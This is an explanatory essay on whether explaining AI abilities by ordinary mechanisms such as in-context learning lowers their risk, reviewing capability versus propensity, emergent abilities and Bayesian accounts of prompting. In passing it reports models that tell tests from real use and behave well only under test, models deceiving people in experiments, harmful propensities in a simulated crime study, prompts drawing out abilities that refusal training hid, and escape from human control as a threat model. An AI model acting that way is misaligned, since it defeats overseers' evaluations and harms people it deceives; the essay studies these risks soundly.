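# Does Explaining an AI Capability by an Ordinary Mechanism Lower Its Risk?

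## What is a capability, what is a mechanism, and what would it mean to lower a risk?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do things that nobody set out to teach them. Researchers who look for an explanation often find an unexciting one. The model may have continued a pattern, worked out the task from a few examples, or played a part that the text suggested. An explanation is ordinary if it draws only on familiar processes like these and doesn't mention goals or general intelligence. AI safety researchers disagree about what such an explanation implies. Some conclude that the ability is less dangerous than it looked, and some go further and hold that learning from the prompt makes language models safe. Others reply that the model still has the ability after it has been explained.

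An article from the Stanford AI Lab describes a sorting task in which the correct label for a sport is "animal" and the correct label for a vegetable is "sport". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, performed the task almost perfectly after reading worked examples, though people rarely write that way. The article tentatively suggests that ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice at copying, swapping and reordering, and that handling reshuffled labels may require little else. Suppose that a model reads five examples of a new puzzle like this and solves the sixth, and that a researcher then shows it did so by matching a pattern. Her finding doesn't change how the model will answer the seventh puzzle, but it may give her good reason to change what she expects of the model on puzzles she hasn't yet tried.

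### How a text predictor comes to do tasks

A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The input is text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the output is a score for every token that might come next. In pre-training, developers feed the network existing text, compare its scores with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly so that the correct token would have scored higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this stage as running over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it may well produce three more questions, because lists of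 questions are common on the internet.

Post-training turns the base model into a usable product. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalise others. The rewards may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers also train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Finally, they add software that gives the model tools, memory and filters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. An argument that starts from "it only predicts the next word" therefore describes the base model much better than the product.

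In-context learning means doing a task from examples or cues in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. The model did this in the sorting puzzle, so its odd labelling disappears in a new conversation without the examples. The Stanford AI Lab article treats in-context learning as a mystery because nobody trains a base model to learn from examples. Developers train the model to predict text, and it acquires the ability to learn from examples in the process.

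### What it takes to have a capability

A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it to do it, under stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the capabilities of concern purely by observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness or experience. Outputs are the right place to start, but a single output can make a model look more or less capable than it is. A model told to answer "57" to every question will give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, without doing any addition. A model may also fail at something it can do because of how the question was worded. For such failures, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, borrow cognitive scientists' distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour on a particular occasion.

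Philosophers have an old analysis of human ability that helps with both problems. It says that a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this to machine learning. Roughly, a model is capable of a task if there are some conditions (a prompt, a way of picking tokens, perhaps tools) in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task. "Aimed at" is meant in a minimal sense that an experimenter can test. The answer should change when she changes something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't, such as "plus" to "the sum of". The model instructed to always reply "57" fails this test because its answer doesn't change when the numbers do.

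This analysis separates several effects that a single score combines. Worked examples in a prompt mostly get the model to attempt the intended task rather than another. Step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly makes attempts rarer, and the ability often survives, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can still draw it out. The analysis fits less well if refusal training works so perfectly that no prompt can produce an attempt. Most people would then say that the ability had gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. The usual fix is to also require that the model has some real probability of producing an output that would accomplish the task.

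How a model does a task can therefore bear on whether it has the capability at all. Suppose the researcher finds that the sorting puzzles and their answers were in the training data. If the model fails when she swaps in new words, it was reciting answers, and she can rightly reject the claim that it is able to sort. But if it still sorts the new words, "it matched a pattern" describes how it does the task. She could use that phrase in either case, so she needs the test with new words to tell which case she has.

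### Capability and propensity

Propensity is how likely a model is to do a thing in the conditions where people use it. A model may be well able to write a threatening letter and almost never write one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, worked out how to measure the two separately. For capability they take a standard formula from educational testing, in which success depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the difficulty b of the task:

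P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The constant a sets how steeply the curve climbs. With a = 1, a model whose ability lies two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time, and extra ability never hurts. Propensities are different, since too much can spoil a result as surely as too little. Offer a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays best on average. A reckless chooser takes the long shot, and a very timid one takes the $10. So each task gets a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the formula multiplies two curves:

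P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the hump so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. As the upper limit goes to infinity, this formula becomes the capability formula.

The team tested this on six families of language models, after shifting the models in either direction on four tendencies: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to make claims about things they don't know. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the fitting, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. Because these tendencies are mild and were induced deliberately, the result is stronger evidence for the distinction between capability and propensity than for any forecast about deceit or sabotage.

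Studies of more harmful behaviour point to the same conclusion. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which had models act as criminals in a simulated setting, found two Claude models nearly identical in how well they carried out each turn but very different in their propensity to "over-harm". Questioning the models afterwards did not reveal this difference, because both refused at high rates under the stronger wordings. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity for unsafe behaviour with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and found the two largely unrelated. Users' votes are a rough measure of ability, and an even rougher measure of dangerous ability, but nobody could have predicted the models' propensities from these ratings.

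### Three kinds of account, and the word "ordinary"

A mechanism is the set of parts and steps inside a system that together produce a behaviour. An explanation of a behaviour need not describe its mechanism. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to explain anything that processes information, and Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. An explanation at the computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. One at the algorithmic level describes the procedure and internal representations the system uses to solve it. One at the implementation level describes the physical parts, or the weights and units, that carry out the procedure. For bird flight, the three explanations would describe the aerodynamics of lift and drag, the pattern of flapping or soaring, and the muscles and feathers.

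The sorting puzzle might be explained at three levels. Computationally, the model predicts the next token, and after five consistent examples the most likely token is the label that fits. Algorithmically, it may compare the new item with the earlier ones and copy the label of the nearest match. At the circuit level, it may rely partly on induction heads, small components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. "It matched a pattern" could mean any of these, and evidence for one is not in itself evidence for another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the related point that using a particular formalism does not commit anyone to a particular level. Researchers can show that a model's answers follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, without showing that anything inside the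 model computes it.

Even a dull explanation at the computational level can predict a specific weakness that few people would have thought to look for. Because developers train models to predict likely text, we would expect the models to do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely string, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report this for GPT-4, a model from 2023. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

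But "ordinary" describes the tone of an account, not a property of the system. "The model matched a pattern" and "the model acquired a new concept from five examples" may both be true reports of the same sorting result. In *How To Think About Large Language Models*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox recounts an October 2024 talk by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, who set out the range of possible descriptions, from layers and next-token prediction up to belief and desire. Shanahan thought the low-level ones not entirely adequate and the psychological ones too human. One of the commentators, Rahul Santhanam, replied that chess computers really do play chess. A functionalist, who defines a capacity by what it does, would say the same. Whoever is right, describing a chess program's moves as arithmetic doesn't make them weaker.

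### Risk and the estimate of risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. On probability, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems could escape human control only if they had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. It also discusses oversight, which may catch problems in time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, likewise lists capabilities, propensities and circumstances of use as separate sources of risk, and includes the level of human oversight among the circumstances. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that judging how likely a capability is to cause harm also requires assessing the propensity to use it.

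Put together, these give four factors, and they multiply:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(has the opportunity, if able) × P(does it, if able and given the opportunity) × P(nobody stops or repairs it in time, if it does)

Suppose a model reads five emails from a manager and writes a sixth in the same style. Its ability is to produce a message that the staff would believe. Opportunity depends on whether it can send mail. Inclination covers whether it would write such a message unprompted and whether it complies when a fraudster asks, in which case most of the malice is the fraudster's. Correction depends on spam filters and on a suspicious accountant. Explaining the ability as the continuation of a pattern does not make the sixth email less convincing, stop the account from sending it, or make the accountant more suspicious.

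The factors also affect one another. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well during tests, so that this one capability makes everything else harder to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models tell the two apart more often than they did a year earlier.

The risk itself, in this sense, is how often harm would follow if this model ran in this setting under these safeguards. An estimate of the risk is what somebody believes about that, and it can move while the model sits untouched on a disk. Where the mechanism is unknown, a sensible estimate averages over the candidates:

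estimated P(harm) = sum over mechanisms of P(mechanism) × P(harm, given that mechanism)

Suppose an analyst gives even odds to two accounts of some ability. Under one, the model would misbehave in 1% of uses, and under the other, in 4%, so her estimate is 2.5%. If she learns that the first account is correct, she should lower her estimate to 1%, even though the model's actual rate was 1% all along. If both accounts imply the same rate of misbehaviour, learning which is true should not change her estimate, however reassuring the true account sounds. She also can't expect in advance that investigating will lower her estimate, because the possible falls and rises balance out. If finding an ordinary mechanism would lower it, failing to find one should raise it somewhat.

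Explaining a capability can lower its risk only if people act on the explanation, for instance by retraining the model, restricting what goes into its prompts, or building a detector for the step that goes wrong. This is presumably why the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, since people are poor at correcting what they cannot follow. But people can also use an explanation in ways that raise the risk. Under the code, a developer may skip independent outside evaluation of a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one. The conditions for qualifying concern foreseeable scenarios, benchmark scores, and known differences in capability, propensity and safeguards. A developer who accepted a reassuring account of the mechanism in place of evidence on those points would lower the risk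 estimate without changing the model, and would skip an evaluation that might have caught the mistake.

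## What is the argument that in-context learning makes language models safe?

The clearest attempt to argue from a mechanism to safety is *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024), by a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath. It argues that a familiar process, in-context learning, explains the abilities that had made large models look alarming, and that this removes one major worry about the models. The paper was first a 2023 preprint and the models it studied are now old, but co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi was still defending a version of the argument with new colleagues in October 2026.

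### Abilities that appear with scale

Larger models predict text better, and the improvement follows smooth curves that researchers call scaling laws, but performance on particular tasks looked much less orderly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), when the score jumped. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion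 parameters, without the changes they had suggested.

If arithmetic can emerge this way, perhaps planning or hacking can too. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws. A sudden jump like this would be harder to handle than a gradual improvement. Lu and colleagues call such potential abilities "latent hazardous abilities".

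Many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed had appeared in few-shot tests, in which the model reads a few worked examples before the question. Lu and colleagues suspected that these tests measured how well a model learns from examples, and that experimenters had mistaken this for skill at arithmetic or understanding of social situations.

### Taking the examples away

The team tested 20 models, from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks. Earlier work had called 14 of the tasks emergent in GPT-3. The team picked seven more at random from the same collection, BIG-bench, and the last was a set of school mathematics problems. Some of the models were base models, and others had gone through instruction tuning, which is post-training on instructions paired with good responses. The team posed the tasks both with five worked examples in the prompt and with none. The crucial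 case was a base model with no examples, because it has nothing to learn from in the prompt and no training in following instructions. To avoid putting base models at a disadvantage, the team reworded their prompts and usually scored a loosely worded answer as the option closest to it in meaning. They also read 50 outputs per task to check that the scoring wasn't missing correct answers.

Two tasks clearly remained emergent without examples in the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3. One tested the grammar of nonsense words, and the other factual knowledge about Hinduism. Lu and colleagues point out that neither requires reasoning. Only the Hinduism task was among the original 14. Two others from the 14, on common misconceptions and multi-step questions, also improved unpredictably, but they ended less than five points above random guessing.

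On nine of the remaining 18 tasks, including logical deduction and school mathematics, the big base model did no better than guessing. On the other nine, it beat guessing by about as much as the smaller models' results would have suggested. The team therefore counted an ability as not emergent either when the model lacked it or when the model had acquired it gradually.

Instruction-tuned models needed a separate explanation because they often do well without examples. Lu and colleagues proposed that instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into something like a set of examples, which it then uses as it would use examples in a prompt. They call this implicit in-context learning. On a web page about the work, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues give the example "What is 920214*2939?". The model might in effect list a few other multiplications with their answers and then continue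 the list, though they don't claim that it does so explicitly.

To test the idea, they compared a 6.7-billion-parameter base model given examples with a much smaller instruction-tuned model given none. There were only five of 21 tasks on which one model clearly beat guessing and the other did not. The team took this overlap as a sign of a shared mechanism, but it is rather weak evidence. Some tasks are easier than others for almost any system trained on text, and a task that neither model could do would also count as agreement. Two models can also succeed at the same task by different methods.

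### From the experiments to safety

Lu and colleagues spread their safety argument over several passages. At its strongest, it runs like this:

1. The existential danger that people fear from language models lies in hazardous abilities, such as independent planning, that appear unpredictably as models grow.
2. The evidence for such abilities is that large models succeed at reasoning tasks on which nobody trained them and at which small models fail.
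3. Without in-context learning, this pattern survives only in tasks of grammar and recall.
4. Instruction-tuned models also succeed through in-context learning, in its implicit form.
5. In-context learning improves predictably with scale, and the user directs it through the prompt.
6. An ability that improves predictably and that the user directs does not pose this kind of threat.

Therefore, the abilities of language models are no evidence of an existential threat.

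This conclusion is about the evidence for one kind of danger. Lu and colleagues say that people could use the models for fake news and phishing, and that they are not ruling out a threat from future AI. But the paper goes further when it describes its contribution as "affirming their safety", and the preprint, as quoted in a forum post titled *Linkpost*, mentioned a "complete lack of latent hazardous abilities in LLMs".

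The University of Bath's 2024 announcement went further still, calling the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and saying that developers could keep deploying them without safety concerns, apart from misuse. It also said that larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, but later models have gained them. Its example of the main finding also fits the results poorly. It attributed the ability to answer questions about social situations to in-context learning, but in the team's own results the large base model scored above chance on such questions with no examples in the prompt.

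Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, was more careful. In TU Darmstadt's announcement, *LLMs* (2024), she said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". In her account, the evidence did not show that complex thinking skills tied to specific threats emerge. That is a reasonable reading of a negative result. A search that finds no dangerous ability should lower an estimate of risk, and should lower it more if the search was likely to find the ability had it existed. Short questions about proverbs or shuffled objects would reveal little about whether a model can make long-range plans.

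Lu and colleagues write that "the specific mechanisms governing ICL do not impact our argument" (ICL is in-context learning). They would draw the same conclusion whether the model infers a hidden task in line with Bayes' rule or runs something like a small training process inside itself. The argument therefore rests on two claims about behaviour, that the ability grows predictably and that users control it, even though it looks like an inference from mechanism to safety. Finding a more ordinary mechanism for in-context learning would not strengthen it.

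### Whether a predictable ability is a harmless one

Lu and colleagues argue that in-context learning and instruction tuning are predictable because they already have some effect in smaller models, and therefore don't "pose a threat". Predictability does help. According to CSET's explainer, sudden jumps are risky because a threat may arrive before anyone has had time to prepare, and a good forecast gives people that time. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that its next model will write working break-in code for 60% of known software flaws. Careful organisations can patch their systems before the release, but the code will work as well against everyone else as if nobody had predicted it. The forecast makes it more likely that somebody prevents the harm, but it doesn't change what the model can do. Wei and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, when they urged attention to risks that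 increase with scale "even if they are not emergent".

There is also the matter of what exactly is predictable. A general skill can improve smoothly while success at a particular task arrives quite abruptly. The arithmetic comes from another attempt to deflate emergent abilities. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a model's average prediction error per token, its loss, falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

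loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The chance of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss(N)), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the chance of success is roughly p^L, assuming errors are independent. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get a five-digit answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit this rises to 17%, and at 90% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls in even steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

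Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits, the sudden improvement became gradual, and when they added more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team could also produce "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. In the paper, the team is more cautious and doesn't rule out that language models may have emergent abilities.

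The smooth curve reassures only people who have it before the ability appears. For anyone who wants to use an ability, for good or ill, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program that almost runs is little better than no program. CSET's explainer makes this point and adds that Schaeffer and colleagues found their smoother measures after others had discovered the jumps. It isn't obvious what the equivalent measure would be for something like help with planning a biological attack. Researchers at the RAND Corporation tested that kind of help by having groups of people spend hundreds of hours on plans, some with a language model and some without.

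Some jumps remain even under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two broad exams at different points in training, scoring them partly by the probability they gave to the correct choice. Performance still rose sharply only after the loss had dropped below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used to set up their training. On an addition task, their scores fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. Chance can therefore help determine whether a particular model acquires an ability, which limits what anyone can forecast from size alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), a textbook-style treatment, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

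Defenders of the in-context learning theory seem to accept that gradual growth can have sudden results. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) summarise the theory as the view that in-context learning becomes more powerful with scale until it reaches a critical point and can solve a specific task. If this is right, someone could predict how in-context learning will grow and still be surprised by the results.

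### Abilities that need a prompt

Lu and colleagues also discount what models do with examples because they see learning from a prompt as comparable to ordinary training, and say that success after either one doesn't show that a model inherently has an ability. Their web page describes a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which may become excellent at this but remain poor at other kinds of logical reasoning. This is a sound warning against generalising from one task to another, but it gives no reason to deny that the model can do the task it was trained on.

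Worked examples mostly get a base model to attempt the intended task. If it fails a logic puzzle without them, it may never have attempted an answer. Bonial and colleagues gave a base model the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answered 12. The examples showed that it should add one to each sum, but the model had to do the addition itself. Having to paste in a few examples would barely slow down someone who wanted to use such an ability to commit fraud.

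User control likewise protects only against harms that the user doesn't want. That protection also weakens as the theory expands to cover chatbots. Explicit examples show the model how to do the task, but in implicit in-context learning the user names a task and the model fills in the rest. A user who asks for a result without specifying the steps therefore leaves the planning to the model.

In the forum discussion of the 2023 preprint, one reader reached the opposite conclusion to the paper's. The reader argued that if in-context learning accounts for most of the surprising abilities, then those abilities are more accessible than people had thought, and inventive prompting may draw much stronger ones out of existing models. On this view, the finding should make people expect advanced AI sooner. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper was about existential threat, and that nothing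 suggested models could plan or reason independently of what their prompts required. The author added that if models turned out to solve a new task, that ability would not be truly emergent either. The reader agreed that models wouldn't "wake up on their own", but pointed out that they compute only when someone prompts them, so all of their abilities appear in response to prompts.

The reader was mostly concerned with capability and how easily people could reach it, while the author was mostly concerned with whether a model would do something nobody had asked for, which is closer to propensity, so they could both be right. The reader's expectation has some support in CSET's explainer, which notes that models became much better at mathematics when asked to "think step by step", a technique people discovered after training. But if no newly discovered ability can count as emergent, as the author's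 reply implies, then no discovery can count against the theory, and calling an ability "not emergent" doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

### Extrapolation from training data

The group's later work focuses more on limits. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and compared them with base models given examples. The two kinds of model tended to do well or badly on the same tasks. Both got worse when informative labels such as "Premise" were replaced with "Input 1", and both did poorly with prompts in Scottish Gaelic. On the BIG-bench tasks, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't solve with examples. The researchers infer that pre-training data limits both kinds of model, and that talk of an existential threat is "overstated".

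Their results suggest that instruction tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. They are weaker evidence about the upper limit of what training could achieve, because two models can do poorly on the same tasks without either being near that limit. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the tuning drew on 37 existing language tasks but did not include the reward-based training in long reasoning that has since contributed much of the progress. The finding also raises a concern, because a developer who withholds the tuned version but releases the base model still releases any ability the base model already has.

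Bonial and colleagues give the current version of the theory in a paper revised on 22 October 2026. They call it context-directed extrapolation, meaning that a model extends patterns from its training data (its "priors") and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. They place this between the view that models merely parrot likely text and the view that they reason as people do. To show that models do more than parrot, they point out that a model can read a single definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles" for indulging in frivolity, and then interpret the phrase in new sentences. Their evidence against humanlike reasoning includes a 2023 study in which the best models scored 0.4 at spotting a social blunder in a story, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. Those were Flan-T5 models, so we can infer little from the comparison about the models of 2026.

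The theory predicts that changes to the context that keep a task's meaning should affect results more than changes that keep its surface form but disrupt the cue for the right prior. This is odd, because if cues select the priors, one would expect a disrupted cue to do more damage. The second prediction is about what Bonial and colleagues call the "Apply" level, where a model must work out for itself how to use what it has learned. Results on these problems should vary widely when the relevant priors are weak or ambiguous, even if the model does well on tests of memory and basic understanding.

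Bonial and colleagues also say what would count against their account, which the earlier forum reply did not. The account would be "incomplete" if a model maintained its Apply-level performance after testers changed the context to rule out help from training priors. Such a test is hard to run on a model trained on much of the web, especially if its developer doesn't disclose the training data. It is even harder because Bonial and colleagues count patterns from post-training as priors. A model could learn from rewards to construct long and original arguments, and its success would still qualify as extrapolation from training.

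Bonial and colleagues' boldest safety claim is that language models will "never gain 'agency' in the ICL setting", because the examples a user provides always limit what the models do. But they restrict their claims to text-only models. They exclude systems that use tools and agentic systems, in which a model acts over many steps, because memory, feedback and extra computation can materially change what a model can do. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves out the systems with the most opportunity to cause harm. In an agentic system, software typically feeds the model's outputs and the results of its actions back into the next prompt, so the user no longer writes all of the text that directs the model.

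Bonial and colleagues also think their account reduces the need to attribute intent or deception to models, since a prompt can induce many apparently strategic behaviours by eliciting particular priors. That may well explain why a model deceives someone in an experiment, but how often it would do so in ordinary use depends on how often similar prompts occur there. They advise people who deploy models to keep prompts in a standard form where possible, test regularly with questions that go against familiar patterns, and require human involvement in high-impact decisions.

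## How does in-context learning work as implicit inference?

How in-context learning works matters to anyone estimating risk, because it affects what to expect from prompts that nobody has tried, although Lu and colleagues held that their safety argument doesn't depend on it. One influential explanation is implicit inference, in which the model infers what kind of document it has been given and continues it accordingly. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave this idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their account, a prompt gives the model evidence about which of the patterns it has already learned the text is following, rather than teaching it a new task.

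### Hidden concepts

Most documents keep to one subject and one format. A short biography might give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, without being labeled a biography. Xie and colleagues call this unstated pattern the document's concept. A base model that hasn't inferred the concept will be bad at predicting the next token. After "Albert Einstein was German", for example, an occupation is likely to come next in a biography but not in a list of nationalities. The earlier sentences are evidence for the concept, so a network that learns to predict whole documents well also learns to infer their concepts.

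Suppose a user writes "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on three lines. Few documents read like this, but the lines follow a pattern of a name and then a nationality. If the model infers that pattern as it would in an ordinary document, it will continue with "Polish", the word GPT-3 gave the highest probability.

The prediction is an average over all the concepts the model has learned:

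P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The first factor is the probability of the output if a particular concept is the right one. The second is the probability of that concept given the prompt, and it acts as a weight. The model can therefore combine several concepts in one prediction. If it gives biographies a weight of 70% and some other kind of document 30%, its prediction is a 70/30 blend of what would come next in each.

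The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(concept | prompt) = P(prompt | concept) × P(concept) / P(prompt)

P(concept) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in the training data. P(prompt | concept) measures how well the concept accounts for the text in the prompt. Dividing the product of the two by P(prompt) makes the weights across concepts add up to one. The result is the posterior, the concept's probability given the prompt.

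### A worked example

Suppose a model has learned two ways of continuing a travel diary. A is an ordinary diary, in which 30% of entries mention food, and B is a keen eater's diary, in which 90% do. A has a prior probability of 0.99 and B has 0.01. Every entry in the prompt mentions food. Each entry is three times as likely under B as under A, so the odds of B against A start at 1 to 99 and triple with each entry. After n entries they are 3ⁿ/99.

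| Entries read, all about food | Probability of way B | Probability that the next entry mentions food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% |
| 2 | 8% | 35% |
| 4 | 45% | 57% |
| 5 | 71% | 73% |
| 6 | 88% | 83% |
| 8 | 99% | 89% |

The last column applies the averaging formula. After five entries, for example, it is 0.71 × 90% + 0.29 × 30%, or about 73%.

Each entry supplies the same amount of evidence as the one before, yet the probability of B barely moves at first, then rises sharply, then levels off. Someone who tested this model with no entries and then with two would find almost no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the prompt had little influence. This is another way a smooth process can produce sudden results, and here the change happens within a single prompt, while the model's size stays the same.

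Making way B rarer in the training data only slightly delays the switch to it. If its prior is ten times lower, at 0.001, its probability is 42% after six entries, 69% after seven and 87% after eight. The switch comes about two examples later, because each example triples the odds and two examples therefore raise them ninefold, which nearly offsets the tenfold cut. Even a thousandfold cut would delay the switch by only about six examples, and only a prior of exactly zero would prevent it permanently. The prior largely determines what the model writes when the prompt contains little evidence, but matters much less when it contains a lot.

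### When the examples are enough

A real prompt is a less natural document than the diary. In the list of famous people, "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that a biography would almost never contain. Such junctions count as evidence too, and they can point to the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues asked when the useful evidence inside the examples outweighs the misleading evidence between them. They modelled each concept as a hidden Markov model, a simple process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and produces a token at each step. For examples that are k tokens long, their distinguishability condition requires that, for every rival concept,

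KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

Each KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) is the average evidence against the rival from one token of an example. The two ε terms are upper limits on the confusion caused by the unnatural start of each example and by the separator between examples. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add KL terms on the left without adding anything on the right.

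If the condition holds, the probability of each rival concept relative to the true one shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer then becomes the one most likely under the true concept, and that no predictor could make fewer errors. When some rivals are too similar to the true concept for the condition to hold, they showed that the extra error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, because concepts that are hard to tell apart tend to give similar answers.

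The proof assumes that the model learned the prompt's concept in training and that it learned the training distribution perfectly. The result is therefore about an ideal predictor of a certain kind of text. It doesn't depend on any feature of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

### Experiments on made-up text

The team built a small artificial dataset called GINC to test whether real networks behave like the ideal predictor. The dataset has 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, made of meaningless strings of letters. Each document follows one of five concepts. A concept sets how likely one kind of item is to follow another, much as nationality follows name in a biography. The team trained networks on these documents, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples, each three to ten tokens long.

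Both transformers and LSTMs learned from the examples. An LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 of the longest examples, the transformers were right 60% to 85% of the time, depending on their size, and the LSTM was right 96% of the time. The two designs are very different, so their shared success suggests that much of the ability to learn in context comes from the structure of the training text.

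The team then removed parts of that structure. When all the training documents followed a single concept, extra examples in the prompt didn't help a transformer, presumably because training had never required it to infer the concept. A transformer trained on random text containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens also failed to learn in context, so varied sequences weren't enough. A transformer trained on the normal data failed when the prompts followed five new concepts. This fits the assumption that the concept must already be familiar from training, although training on more diverse tasks can change the outcome.

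The theory doesn't cover some of the results. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in some settings a network did better with no examples than with a few. GPT-3 shows both effects. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unnatural format of a prompt is distracting at first, and that more examples can make up for this.

Models trained on real text also provide evidence. The Stanford AI Lab article describes tests of 12 models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The experimenters replaced the correct answers in the worked examples with random picks from the available options. A conventional learning program would learn nothing useful from such examples, but the models did only slightly worse than with correct ones and much better than with none. Accuracy fell by up to 16 points when the experimenters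 replaced the questions with unrelated sentences, or the answers with unrelated words. These results make sense if the examples mainly help a model recognise a familiar task, since the topic, the format and the range of answers are all clues. The sorting puzzle with reshuffled labels is harder to explain this way, because the model had to learn the pairings from the prompt.

### A law for how performance grows

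If models really do weigh concepts in this way, Bayes' rule should also predict how quickly they improve as a prompt gets longer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this. In the version with one intended task and one alternative, the probability that the model assigns to the correct next example after n examples is

P(next) = (ρ₁ · p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ · p₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁ · p₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ · p₂^(Kn))

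Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors of the two tasks, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of an example of the intended kind under each task. K measures how much the model updates on each example, where K = 1 is one full Bayesian update. With priors of 0.01 and 0.99, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and K = 1, the formula reproduces the last column of the diary table.

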